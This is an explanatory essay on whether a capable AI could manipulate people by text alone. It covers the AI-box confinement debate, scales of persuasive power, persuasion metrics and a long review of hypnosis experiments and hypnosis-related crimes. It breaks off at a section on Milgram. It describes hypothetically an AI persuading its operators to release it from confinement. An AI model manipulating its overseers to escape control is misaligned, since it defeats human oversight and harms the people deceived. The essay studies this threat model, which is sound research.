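# How persuasive an AI would need to be to manipulate people through text and images

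## What does it mean to say that humans are not secure against persuasion?

AI persuasion occurs when AI systems change people's beliefs, wishes or actions by communicating with them. Much of it is ordinary and harmless, as when a chatbot talks a user into trying a different recipe. But some writers on AI risk think a capable enough AI could get people to do what served its goals using only text and images. They express this by saying that humans are not secure, a phrase borrowed from computer security.

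The claim that humans are not secure against persuasion matters because it challenges a plan many people think of soon after hearing about the dangers of powerful AI. The plan is to keep the AI on a sealed machine, without robots, money or an internet connection, and let it exchange messages only with its operators. But the operators can let the AI out, so the plan fails if it can persuade them to. Sceptics reply that people are stubborn, that words are weak, and that anyone can go on typing "no". The two sides often misunderstand each other, because "humans are not secure" can mean anything from the truism that people fall for fraud to the claim that an AI could control their minds.

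### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasive language models, notes that authors define persuasion and deception in different ways. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the change. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom the company asked in 2022 to check whether LaMDA, a conversational language model, used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient, though nobody at Google had intended this, and he went public with his belief after a supervisor put him on leave.

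Persuasion is better defined broadly, as changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. A definition limited to belief would leave out a gambler who knows the odds but lets a friend talk him into one more bet. The target is the person being persuaded.

Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. A salesman who invents a rival buyer is manipulating, while a doctor who shows a patient the trial results is persuading without manipulation. Manipulation does not require lies. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, includes true but misleading statements and the subtler practice of choosing which facts to look for. For example, a prosecutor might order only the tests likely to incriminate the accused, then report every result honestly. Linch also includes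 changing what people expect of one another. A general who believes that all the other generals support a coup has a reason to join it, and if enough generals believe this, it becomes true.

Persuasion here does not include coercion, which is getting someone to act by force or the threat of it. The two can overlap. One contributor to the LessWrong post and discussion *My brush with superhuman persuasion* concluded that the most effective persuasion is blackmail or bribery, so long as the target believes that the blackmailer will follow through. An AI confined to a screen cannot use physical force itself, so its threats work only on someone who believes that it can carry them out, and producing that belief takes persuasion. Linch excludes only "unskilled" coercion and "unskilled" payment. It is simpler to exclude all threats, because nobody doubts that people give in to them and the dispute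 is about how much a persuader can achieve without them.

### What the comparison with software amounts to

Suppose a programmer reserves memory for a name of up to fifty letters but forgets to check the length. Ordinary users never notice, because their names are shorter. But an attacker can enter a much longer "name", and the extra characters overwrite memory that controls what the program does next. If the attacker chooses those characters well, the computer starts to carry out the attacker's instructions. The attacker can do this through input alone, without stealing a password or touching the hardware.

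The claim is that human minds have flaws of this kind. If so, years of sensible behaviour do not show that a person is safe, just as years of handling ordinary names did not show that the program was safe. A flaw can go unnoticed until someone finds an input that triggers it, and an attacker needs only one such input.

Persuading people differs from attacking software in obvious ways. Someone attacking software can usually get a copy of it, try a million inputs in private, and expect the one that works to work on every other copy. An attacker has no copy of a person to practise on, and what persuades one person may not persuade another. People can also walk away, take time to think or ask a friend. But an AI system with millions of users gets a great deal of practice on people in general, if not on the particular person it needs to persuade. The comparison with software makes it conceivable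 that people have similar flaws, but it isn't evidence that they do.

The term "secure" is useful here because security engineers define it in terms of who is attacking, how many attempts they get, and what the system is meant to prevent. A four-digit PIN protects well against a thief who gets three tries, but not against one who gets ten thousand, which is enough to try every combination.

### A weak, a middle and a strong reading

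Put those questions to "humans are not secure" and it comes apart into at least three claims.

On the weak reading, a persuader can sometimes lead some people into harmful acts. For example, an accounts clerk might wire the firm's money to a stranger posing by email as the boss. On the middle reading, a persuader with enough skill and time could do this to any given person. For example, an engineer who knows the usual tricks and has sworn never to release a confined AI might still release it after a month of conversation. On the strong reading, for any person and any act, some input would make that person do it. For example, some paragraph would make a contented woman walk off a roof after reading it.

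One well-documented fraud is enough to show that the weak reading is true. The open questions are how many people can be persuaded, how serious an act they can be persuaded to perform, and how much effort it takes.

The middle reading needs different evidence, from attempts to persuade people whom the persuader did not choose and who had decided to resist. Successes with volunteers, or with victims whom a swindler picked for their gullibility, are barely relevant. The question is whether the share of people who give in keeps rising as the persuader becomes more skilled and spends more time with them, or levels off with some people still resisting. A levelling-off among human persuaders would count against the middle reading but would not refute it, since a better persuader might succeed with the people who were still resisting.

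Failed attempts at persuasion could not refute the strong reading, however many there were, because people will only ever try a tiny fraction of the possible messages. Even ten-word messages, drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand words, come in 10^40 possible sequences. The evidence therefore has to come from how the brain handles what it sees and reads, and from hypnosis, the closest thing to the strong reading that people have claimed to observe.

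### How the claim arose

The claim grew out of an argument about confinement. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such machines and use their results safely. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and offered a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Given years of your own time, he argued, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free (quoted by satchlj in *satchlj's Shortform*). Giving such advice is a form of persuasion, and it needs no trickery that the masters could spot.

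At Vinge's ratio, the prisoner has about 19,000 years to think for every week that passes for the masters. This is less of an advantage than it seems, because the prisoner still gets only a week's worth of messages, and influencing particular people depends on knowing things about them that the prisoner can't learn by thinking alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known proponent of the claim, was making it by December 1998. A member of a mailing list had called it far-fetched that an AI would break out of any containment whatever. Yudkowsky (1998) replied first with an example from software: Sun had designed the Java programming language with security as a main purpose, and still had to announce a flaw in it. He then argued that human brains devote a great deal of machinery to persuasion, which evolved in contests with other humans, and that defences tuned to one kind of attacker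 leave openings for another. A superintelligence that understood the whole system could quite likely "dangle us on puppet strings". Two sentences later he made the much more modest point that "it only needs one human to create an opening". He thus moved from the strong reading of the claim to the weak one without noting the change. The evolutionary argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but it does not identify any specific opening.

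The slogan appears in an imagined dialogue on a 2002 web page. One speaker proposes sealing the AI in a machine, and the other answers "Humans are not secure", adding that an AI that thinks faster and better than a human "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Yudkowsky called this "the very strong claim under dispute" and proposed to test it with the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which one person, as a confined AI, tries by text alone to get another to agree to release it. Whatever the outcome, the role-play tests much less than whether an AI could take over a mind. It tests whether one resolute person will agree to one thing after a couple of hours, which is an instance of the middle reading.

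Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* contains the best short argument for the middle reading. According to the essay, when people say they can't imagine any words that would make them open the box, this means only that their brain has searched for a path to that outcome and not yet found one. That is correct, so being unable to imagine such words doesn't prove that a person is safe, but the argument doesn't establish whether such a path exists.

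In all these versions, persuasive power is a by-product of vast general intelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, instead predicted on 25 October 2023 that AI systems would become superhuman at persuasion long before their general intelligence passed the human level, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (post reproduced in Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). If persuasion comes first, people will face the danger while AI systems are still mediocre at other things, and researchers can look for it in the systems they already have. The order is still disputed. Linch thinks superhuman persuasion is reasonably likely in the near future, but by December 2026 had come to think it somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated.

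### Caplan's ten words

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bluntly denies that people are this vulnerable to persuasion. He is confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not put together ten words that would make him kill himself, because, he says, words don't work that way. He has also bet against AI ending the world. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile or indifferent AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

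The ten-word challenge is a convincing reply to the strong reading, and most people who try it on themselves will side with Caplan. But it tests the strong reading where it is easiest to refute, because it combines the most extreme act with a very short message and a man who has been forewarned. Someone who fully accepts the reply can still believe that a patient persuader with a year of daily conversation would get most people to do something disastrous.

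Caplan has broader grounds for doubt. On the Utilitarian Podcast, he grouped AI risk with the fanciful stories that have always gripped the human imagination. A few of these came true, such as flight and the moon landings, but most, such as immortality and rings of invisibility, did not. He also said that it is really hard to persuade anyone over thirty of anything important, and gave the example of evolution, which about half of Americans reject despite arguments he considers ironclad.

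The example may not help his case, because it shows that people resist sound arguments, which does not make them hard to manipulate. Someone who cannot follow the evidence on evolution, or does not care to, has to judge by who is speaking, what friends think and how the conclusion feels. This is usually a sensible defence against clever talkers, but a manipulator can exploit those same cues. A man who dismisses a biology textbook may still give his savings to a stranger who has been kind to him for six months.

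### Two scales of persuasive power

People use two scales to describe the wide range of persuasive ability between "can sell a car" and "can make anyone do anything". One has five levels and came out of debate on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the argument about AI risk. Linch proposed the other, a set of tiers, in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

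| Level on the ladder | What a persuader at that level can do | Nearest Forethought tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Talks people into some things, but less well than a friend or a fairly good salesman | Below the median human |
| 2. Ordinary human | Does as well as a friend who badly wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealership | Median human to median professional |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Gives some people wholly new goals, as Hitler or Steve Jobs did | Peak human |
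| 4. Hypnotic | Gets much stronger effects than any human, either by tailoring its approach to each of a great many people (4a) or by means that seem uncanny (4b) | Superhuman |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Brings about any act of which the body is capable | None |

The ladder's author would be surprised if anything above 4a turned out to be possible, but 4a is already superhuman by Linch's definition. Linch defines a superhuman persuader as one that is meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions, such as better than Bill Clinton at politics and better than Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. It does not need "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack a mind as a software exploit hijacks a program. Two people can therefore agree on everything an AI will be able to do and still disagree about whether "superhuman persuasion" is possible, because one means a persuader better than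 Clinton and the other means level 5.

Linch's sense is more useful, and it makes the superhuman tier easier to believe in. No human is persuasive to everyone, but most people are open to persuasion by someone, whether a preacher, a salesman or a lover. An AI that matched the best human persuader for each target would therefore outdo every actual human. The weak point of this argument is that famous persuaders owed much of their success to things other than talk, such as an office, a product or a national crisis, and an AI on a screen starts with none of these.

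The words "several dimensions" also mean that a verdict needs evidence from more than one kind of persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems beat expert humans in text conversations, but that is one kind. Linch places the AI systems of mid-2026 between the professional and the peak human in laboratory settings, and between the median human and the professional in the real world.

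### How researchers measure persuasion

Conclusions like these rest on experiments, most of which share a design. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treated group, which gets the persuasive message or conversation, or a control group, which doesn't. Afterwards everyone answers the same question or faces the same choice. Because the assignment was random, researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the message if it is larger than chance would produce. Without a control group, they couldn't tell how many people the message persuaded and how many would have agreed anyway.

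Researchers usually report the effect as the difference between the groups in percentage points. If 20% of the control group sign a petition and 30% of the treated group do, the effect is 10 percentage points. When participants mark their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, the effect is the difference between the groups' averages.

This figure hides how much room the message had to work in. One in five of these people would have signed regardless, and no message could win them. The persuasion rate allows for that. It is the share whom the message changed, out of the people it reached who were not already convinced. When it reaches everyone in the treated group, the formula is:

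persuasion rate = (treated share − control share) / (1 − control share)

With the invented figures above, the rate is (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125, or 12.5%. Out of every hundred people, eighty would not have signed without the message, and it persuaded ten of them. If the shares were 80% and 90% instead, the effect would still be 10 points, but the rate would be 50%, because the message would have persuaded ten of the twenty people who would not otherwise have signed. The formula assumes that the message put nobody off. If it persuaded fourteen people and deterred four who would otherwise have signed, the formula would give the same rate.

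What people say can also differ from what they do. *Artificial Influence* draws on 1953 work by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, who distinguished opinions, the answers people usually give to a question, from attitudes, their inclination to approach or avoid something. The paper considers changes of attitude more dangerous because they are closer to action. Hovland's group also warned that a person may seem persuaded but show no lasting change in behaviour, so a questionnaire filled in five minutes after a conversation can overstate the persuader's influence.

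Both measures are also averages, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about security from them. A rate of 12.5% could mean that everyone who had not been going to sign was slightly persuadable, and one in eight happened to sign that day. More skill and more time might then persuade the others too, which leaves room for the middle reading. The rate could equally mean that one in eight would have signed anything and the other seven could not be persuaded at all. In that case, security depends on whether any of the persuadable people has access to something that needs protecting.

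## Can hypnosis make people act against their will?

Hypnosis is the usual example of one person controlling another by words alone. Volunteers in stage shows do ridiculous things and often say afterwards that they couldn't stop themselves. If hypnosis overrode the will, at least one known way of talking could make people do things they had refused to do, and the strong reading would seem much less far-fetched. Researchers have been testing this since the nineteenth century, at first with rubber daggers and later with live snakes and nitric acid.

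### What happens in a session

A session begins with an induction, in which the hypnotist asks the person to relax and concentrate and says, for instance, that their eyes are growing heavy. The hypnotist then makes suggestions, which describe experiences the person is about to have rather than giving orders. Heap (2025) points out in *Hypnosis and Will* that "Lift your right arm" is an order, whereas a hypnotist who wants a hypnotic response says that the arm feels so light that it will start to rise. Someone who responds feels the arm going up by itself.

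Martin Orne, an American psychiatrist who worked on hypnotic control for decades, described a typical session with a responsive stranger in *On the construct of hypnosis* (1980). The hypnotist gets the person's arm to float upwards and tries a few other standard effects. He then says that the person will forget the session until he starts writing notes, and will smooth their hair whenever he takes off his glasses. The instruction about the hair is a posthypnotic suggestion, which takes effect after the session, usually on a cue. Afterwards the person can recall only one or two fragments. The hypnotist takes off his glasses twice, and each time the person touches their hair. When he picks up his pen, the person remembers most of the session.

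Orne argued that observers are interested in hypnosis because the subject's experience appears to change. Anyone would smooth their hair if asked politely, but here the arm seemed to move on its own and the memory seemed to be gone. The observers would lose interest if they learned they were watching actors rehearse a play, even though the movements were exactly the same.

### Who responds

People differ greatly in hypnotic suggestibility, measured by how many standard suggestions they respond to after an induction. The most common test, the Harvard Group Scale of Hypnotic Susceptibility, takes about an hour and consists of an induction and twelve tasks. *HGSHS-5:G* (Zech, Riegel and colleagues, 2024) lists the tasks. The first three suggest that the participant's head is falling forward, their eyes are closing and their outstretched hand is sinking. The next seven suggest that they cannot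 lift one arm, separate their locked fingers, bend the other arm, shake their head or open their closed eyes, that their hands are drifting together, and that a fly is buzzing around them. The last two are a posthypnotic suggestion and a suggestion to forget the session. Participants then use a booklet to score one point for each suggestion they followed.

Zech and colleagues pooled fifteen studies that had used the full scale on a total of 1,963 people. They dropped the amnesia task, which most of the studies had reported inconsistently, so the top score was 11. About 12% of people scored low (0 to 3), 57% medium (4 to 7) and 31% high (8 or more). The share of high scorers ranged from 17% in one study to 48% in another. Orne estimated that an induction profoundly affects about 15% of people and hardly affects another 5 to 10%. The gap between 15% and 31% is partly due to the choice of cutoff,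 since the line between 7 and 8 is arbitrary.

Even these figures probably overstate how responsive the public is to hypnosis. Most of the participants were students, nearly three-quarters were women, and many had volunteered for a study of hypnosis. Zech and colleagues also looked at a short version of the scale, with five of the twelve tasks. In each of the five, people are told they can't make a movement and then try to make it. Four studies had given this version to surgical patients and other people with no special link to hypnosis, and 37% of these people responded to none of the tasks. In the older studies, only 13% had failed all of the same five. Some of the difference may arise because the full scale opens with easier tasks, which could make people more responsive to the later ones, and nobody had yet given both versions to the same group. Still, a persuader who relied on hypnosis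 could expect little effect on a large part of the public.

### Snakes and acid

The old debate about hypnosis and crime was hard to settle because each side held a view that no result could overturn. Orne (1972), in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, cites the psychologist W. R. Wells, who held that hypnosis can compel anyone and that people who refuse were not hypnotised deeply enough. On the other side, he cites the hypnotist Milton Erickson, who thought it can compel nobody, so anyone who complies must have wanted to do it anyway. Orne had proposed a better question in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis* (1962): can a hypnotist get someone to do something under hypnosis that the same hypnotist, with the same relationship to that person, could not get them to do without it?

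The early experiments did not come close to answering this question. In the 1880s, French investigators gave hypnotised people rubber daggers, or sugar that they called poison, and told them to kill. At least some acted out the killings. At the Salpêtrière, a hospital in Paris, one woman committed a series of these mock murders in front of visiting judges and magistrates. After the visitors left, the students suggested to her that she was alone and would undress. She woke up at once. Apparently she had known all along, at some level, which requests were make-believe.

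In 1939, L. W. Rowland tested whether hypnotised people would do things that looked dangerous. *Social control in the psychological experiment* (Orne and Evans, 1965) describes his study and its sequel. Rowland asked two deeply hypnotised people to reach into a box and pick up a rattlesnake, which he told them was a coil of rope. One reached in at once but hit a pane of glass too clean to see. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to continue. Two more hypnotised people reached for the snake without being told it was rope, and another two threw what they had been told was dangerous sulphuric acid at an assistant's face. For comparison, Rowland asked forty-two unhypnotised people to pick up the snake. All but one were frightened and would not go near the box.

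In 1952 P. C. Young reported a similar experiment with eight deeply hypnotised people. Seven of them followed suggestions to handle snakes and throw nitric acid, tasks they recoiled from when awake. For years writers cited the two studies as evidence that hypnosis can make people do dangerous and criminal things.

Rowland and Young pressed the hypnotised people hard to go through with it, but asked the unhypnotised people without the same pressure. The groups therefore differed in both hypnosis and pressure, and either might explain the results.

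Orne and Frederick Evans repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney in 1960, with a control group to separate the effects of hypnosis from those of pressure. They chose six students who went into deep hypnosis easily and six who had not responded at all in at least two long sessions. The second six were simulators, whom Evans told to fool an experienced hypnotist by pretending to be hypnotised. Orne, the hypnotist, did not know which students were simulators, so he could not treat them differently, even by accident. The simulators' behaviour showed what he could get people to do without hypnosis.

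Each student sat in front of a lit box and took out a coin, a piece of chalk, a gecko and a harmless tree snake. An assistant wearing X-ray gloves then put in a venomous red-bellied black snake, and a sheet of glass slid silently across the opening. Orne told the student to pick the snake up. He then poured real fuming nitric acid over a halfpenny, let the student watch it dissolve for about a minute, and asked the student to take the coin out with a bare hand and plunge the hand into soapy water. While washing the student's hand, Orne swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. He then said that the student was furious with the assistant and would feel an irresistible urge to throw the acid in the assistant's face.

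Orne and Evans also tested people who were neither hypnotised nor pretending to be. The main results were these.

| Group | How Orne asked | What they tried to do |
|---|---|---|
| Six hypnotised students | Firmly, expecting them to obey | Five did everything; the sixth was too upset by the harmless lizard to go on |
| Six simulators | In the same way, since he could not tell them apart | All six did everything |
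| Six unhypnotised students | As nearly as possible in the same way | Five did both acid tasks, but two of those five refused the snake |
| Six other unhypnotised students | As a question, expecting them to refuse | Three reached for the snake; one took out the coin and threw the acid |
| The five obedient hypnotised students, awake the next day | As a question, not necessarily expecting them to obey | Two reached for the snake and threw the acid; one other took out the coin |

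The results thus depended much more on how Orne asked than on hypnosis. He and Evans also tried the tasks informally on university colleagues, who refused even to take the coin out of the acid, no matter how much the two men pressed them.

### Why the participants felt safe

In interviews afterwards, nearly all the students who had complied said they had felt quite safe. They found the tasks repulsive and were unsure about them, but they assumed that responsible scientists would not let anyone come to harm. Most thought someone had milked the snake of its venom or pulled its fangs. Some doubted that the liquid they put a hand in was acid. Others thought the assistant would duck, and one thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors.

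This was sensible reasoning. Orne gives the example of an experimenter who tells a volunteer that a capsule contains deadly poison, then makes clear that he really wants the volunteer to swallow it. The volunteer assumes he can't mean both, and concludes that the capsule is harmless or that an antidote is at hand, because no scientist could get away with poisoning people. The more firmly the experimenter insists, the more reason the volunteer has to think the act is safe. The same argument applies if the volunteer is hypnotised first.

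Agreeing to be in an experiment makes people much more willing to comply. When Orne asked acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do some push-ups, they asked "Why?" Acquaintances he had asked to take part in an experiment instead asked "Where?" He also tried to find a task so pointless that people would refuse it. He gave them stacks of paper covered in random digits and told them to add up the rows, then tear each finished page into at least thirty-two pieces. They kept going until the experimenters gave up. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers gave a stranger what they took to be dangerous electric shocks, relied on the same willingness.

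The students in Sydney had agreed to help with research and did what they thought it required, so they were not acting against their will. But Orne and Evans said they could not conclude from their study whether hypnosis can make people act against their will. All six simulators did everything they were asked to do, so the hypnotised students could not have outdone them even if hypnosis did add some power to compel.

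There were also small differences between the groups. The hypnotised students recalled being less worried about the consequences than when awake. The simulators seemed more hesitant with the snake but threw the acid more violently, and some threw the beaker as well. The assistant who noted this knew who was pretending, so this evidence is weak, but it suggests that hypnosis changed how the experience felt.

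Later researchers looked for requests that people might refuse. According to Heap, experimenters in the 1960s and 1970s asked people to slander someone, steal, cut up the national flag, mutilate a Bible, make homosexual advances and deal in heroin. A significant number of hypnotised people complied, but by Heap's account, people pretending to be hypnotised were just as likely to. William Coe and two colleagues devoted a 1973 paper to the experimental and ethical problems of such tests.

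*Testing the Coercive Power of Hypnosis* (Parrish, Duane and colleagues, 1975) used the flag and Bible tasks with highly suggestible people and simulators. A quarter of all the participants refused one task or the other. The method was an improvement because experimenters can't use a pane of glass to prevent the harm of mutilating a Bible, and because, if some simulators refuse, hypnotized people could comply more often than simulators do. But Parrish and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether hypnosis had an effect.

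A more direct test is to ask people to resist. In the 1920s Young let his participants choose one suggestion from a list before the session and try not to follow it. They succeeded even in deep hypnosis. Wells repeated the experiment in 1940 and found the opposite. Orne thought each man had probably passed on his own expectations to his participants. That is plausible, since Wells believed hypnosis compels people and presumably sounded as if he did. If so, people who expect to be powerless may behave as if they were, and a hypnotist may gain some control just because both people believe the hypnotist has it.

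### A special state, or ordinary suggestion?

Whether hypnosis could compel people depends partly on what it is. Some researchers think that an induction puts people into a special state of mind. *The influence of experience and modality of presentation* (Rasch and Cordi, 2024) quotes one such definition, which describes hypnosis as a state of consciousness with focused attention, less awareness of the surroundings and a greater capacity to respond to suggestion. Others think that hypnosis is a more familiar kind of behaviour, in which people know what is supposed to happen, want it to happen, and play the part wholeheartedly.

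Hypnotic induction matters less than its reputation suggests. Hippolyte Bernheim, one of the French pioneers, observed that suitable people show every hypnotic effect without a formal induction. For some other people, an induction isn't enough. Fernández Aguado's *Psychological Manipulation, Hypnosis, and Suggestion* cites 1974 work by T. X. Barber and colleagues, who gave the same suggestions to hypnotised people and to strongly motivated people who weren't hypnotised. Both groups responded in the same way.

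Orne saw no solid evidence of a brain change unique to hypnosis, but he believed that the changes in perception and memory were real to those who had them. Research on hypnotic pain relief also suggests that people really feel such changes. Reviews disagree about whether suggestible people benefit more from hypnotic treatment in general, but Rasch and Cordi report that the reviews fairly consistently find that such people get more pain relief.

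Neither theory implies obedience. Hypnotic suggestibility is a talent for experiencing what is suggested, and it doesn't seem to go with a general willingness to obey. Orne was struck by a 1961 finding that people who couldn't be hypnotised were, if anything, more willing to exert themselves for the experimenter than people who could. So a high Harvard score doesn't make someone an easy victim for every kind of persuader.

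People who believe hypnosis is a special state argue more convincingly that a hypnotist could deceive people about what they are doing. A man who would never shoot himself might pull the trigger if he saw the gun as a cigarette lighter. In 1947, the military psychologist John Watkins reported telling a hypnotised soldier that an officer was Japanese and to attack him. Several people had to hold the soldier back. This kind of deception would manipulate people by changing what they saw, without changing their values.

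Orne objected that the soldier had been given an excellent excuse for hitting an officer, and that people were standing by to make sure nobody got hurt. He also objected that hypnotic hallucinations are never complete. Someone told that a chair is empty will not sit on the person in it, and someone who cannot see a chair still walks around it. Rowland's snake experiment lends a little support to Orne's view. Of the two people told that the snake was a rope, one woke up and refused, while the two who were not told this both reached in.

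### Crimes blamed on hypnosis

Researchers can't ask subjects to do real harm in experiments, so the best evidence should come from court cases. Orne reviewed the criminal literature and found three cases that had been studied in reasonable detail.

In the first, known as the Heidelberg case, a young woman met a man on a train who claimed to be a healer. Over several years he took a large amount of money from her, had sex with her and got her to have sex with his friends. She also tried repeatedly to kill her husband, and later said the healer had planted the idea by posthypnotic suggestion, though her word was the only evidence for this. A court convicted him of larceny and practising medicine without a licence.

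The second victim was a shy German schoolteacher whose father had recently died. A neighbour thirteen years older visited him every day and did him favours. The neighbour reportedly talked him into drowsiness and then into hypnosis without his noticing. Over five years the teacher handed over money and filed false insurance claims. To test his power, the neighbour also suggested that the teacher would shoot himself in the left hand. The teacher shot himself in the left elbow and believed it was an accident. Orne found this the hardest incident to explain away. But the account rests largely on what the teacher remembered under hypnosis, and people under hypnosis often invent memories without knowing it, and sometimes lie.

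The third and most famous case is a bank robbery in Copenhagen. On 29 March 1951 Palle Hardrup fired into the ceiling, demanded money and shot two members of staff dead. He gave himself up calmly and said that a guardian spirit had made him do it. According to *Hypnosemordene*, a podcast from Denmark's national museum, a psychiatrist diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia. Early in 1952, Hardrup changed his story and said that the spirit was really Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, an older former cellmate. Both had been in prison for serving the German occupiers, and they had spent their nights there practising yoga and hypnosis. The diagnosis was dropped after a new examination, which concluded that Nielsen had influenced Hardrup, partly by hypnosis. At the trial, policemen stood between the two men because the authorities feared that Nielsen could control Hardrup by catching his eye. In 1954 Nielsen got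 a life sentence and Hardrup indefinite detention.

Orne wrote that the courts had declined to say whether hypnosis was the basis of the crime. The record of Nielsen's later complaint to Strasbourg doesn't fit this well. According to the Committee of Ministers' *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961), Nielsen was sentenced for planning and instigating the crimes "by various means including hypnosis". The Committee found that Denmark had not violated his rights, but it was judging whether the trial was fair and did not need to decide what hypnosis can do.

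The verdict does not settle whether hypnosis can produce a murderer, because Hardrup may have had other motives. Nielsen admitted hypnotising Hardrup but denied that he had the power to make him rob a bank. He accepted some moral responsibility because the two men were founding a political party and he had said they needed money for it. Frederik Strand, the head of Copenhagen's Police Museum, thinks Hardrup's motive was to get that money. Hardrup had been looking for a cause all his life and had found one in Nazism and then another in the party. During the war he had carried a gun in a hated auxiliary police force. He also had an obvious reason to blame someone else. Even Paul Reiter, the psychiatrist who examined Hardrup and thought hypnosis was responsible, held that hypnosis can have this effect only when the act seems morally justified to the person doing it. If a persuader must first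 convert someone to a cause, they are doing what recruiters for violent movements do without hypnosis.

In all three cases the hypnotist and the victim had a long and intense relationship. Orne thought it significant that he could find no case in which a hypnotist had used a stranger in this way. Books that teach hypnosis are easy to get, plenty of unscrupulous people have learned it, and a method for making strangers rob banks would be worth a lot of money. Some crimes might stay hidden if the victims forgot them or never knew they had been hypnotised, but hiding nearly all of them would take much more reliable amnesia than the Harvard task produces.

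### Do laboratory tests understate the danger?

Some people who have worked with hypnosis think these arguments are too reassuring. The psychologist Milton Kline reported an experiment in which a lawyer, who had volunteered for research on hypnosis and the law, exposed himself in what looked like a public place. The police had secretly helped keep the public away. Four of the five hypnotists got him to do it, but only one, whom he already knew well, succeeded by direct suggestion. This request was much closer to real life than a snake in a box, since it put the man's career at risk. But nobody checked whether, without hypnosis, he would have done the same for the hypnotist he knew.

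Kline also described hypnotists who had come to him as patients. One was a doctor who said he used hypnosis to seduce women, and another was a student who said he used it to molest children. A third, also a doctor, had lost his temper with a woman who kept eating between meals, and told her under hypnosis that she would kill her dog if she did it again. She did it again and killed the dog. Orne replied that patients sometimes do such things for therapists who have never heard of hypnosis. This is true, and it shows that hypnosis may not have been needed in these cases, but it may still have helped.

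ICSA Today, a magazine about cults and psychological abuse, says that successful prosecutions of hypnotists, often for sexual exploitation, are "not uncommon". Wójcik (2025), in *Hypnosis as a means of committing a crime*, argues that the law should formally recognise hypnosis as a way of committing crimes. A conviction can show that a practitioner abused a client without her consent, but it can't easily show whether she was unable to refuse because of hypnosis, because she trusted him, or because her eyes were closed and she realised too late what he was doing. The difference hardly matters for protecting clients. But trust and privacy would give a masseur or a priest the same opportunity, so these crimes are poor evidence that hypnosis has a special power.

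The critics are right that an hour with a careful scientist is a poor model of five years with a predatory neighbour. Orne conceded part of this. He thought that agreeing to be hypnotised might bring two people closer and make one more willing to do what the other asked, much as therapy, a sexual relationship or alcohol can. He also allowed that hypnosis might give someone already torn about an act, such as stealing from a person they hated, an excuse to go ahead. He had seen a kitchen helper at a boys' camp, on a hypnotist's suggestion, walk into the director's Sunday service and announce that the director's moustache looked atrocious and would have to go. The director was pompous, and Orne suspected that the helper had enjoyed himself.

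### How much cooperation hypnosis needs

An AI would not need a body to hypnotise someone. The Harvard scale of hypnotic susceptibility is already given from a recording. Rasch and Cordi had 102 students take it twice, once together in a university room and once at home over a video call, and the average score was the same in both settings. A fixed script played through a loudspeaker can do what an induction does, without anyone adapting it to the listener.

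More exposure does not seem to make people respond more strongly to the script. In a second experiment, Rasch and Cordi tested 77 students twice, two weeks apart. In between, some were told to listen to a hypnosis recording every night, some did muscle relaxation and some did neither. The researchers expected hypnosis practice to raise scores, but the average fell from 6.1 to 5.1, with about the same drop in all three groups. Most of the drop came from people who had scored high the first time, and some of it is expected because people selected for high scores tend to score lower when retested. Other researchers have raised scores by explicitly teaching people how to respond, but this requires people who want to learn.

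This need for cooperation sets the clearest limit on hypnosis. Orne remarked that if he told an acquaintance over lunch that the man's eyes were growing heavy, the man would ask whether Orne was feeling all right. The students on the video call had cooperated by signing up, finding a quiet room and muting their microphones. Fernández Aguado adds that people can leave hypnosis whenever they like, and considers this the main difference between hypnosis and an abusive relationship. An operator who has been told not to trust a confined AI can refuse to go along with its attempt to hypnotize him.

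Real hypnosis therefore falls well short of the "hypnotic" level on the LessWrong ladder, which requires effects much stronger than any human can achieve. It does not support the strong reading. It is weaker evidence against the middle reading, because hypnosis is only one technique and nobody has shown that a better persuader would need it. The acts that Orne found hardest to dismiss, such as the teacher's shot and the attacks on the husband, came after someone had spent a long time winning a lonely or suffering person's trust. A persuader with that much time and trust might have got the same results without hypnotic induction.

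## How far can one person move another without force?

The neighbour and the cellmate in the hypnosis cases had years to influence their victims. Other persuaders have got ordinary people to do alarming things within hours, without hypnosis or physical force. The best-measured example took place in a laboratory at Yale, and one of the most disturbing took place in the back offices of American restaurants.

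### Milgram's shock machine

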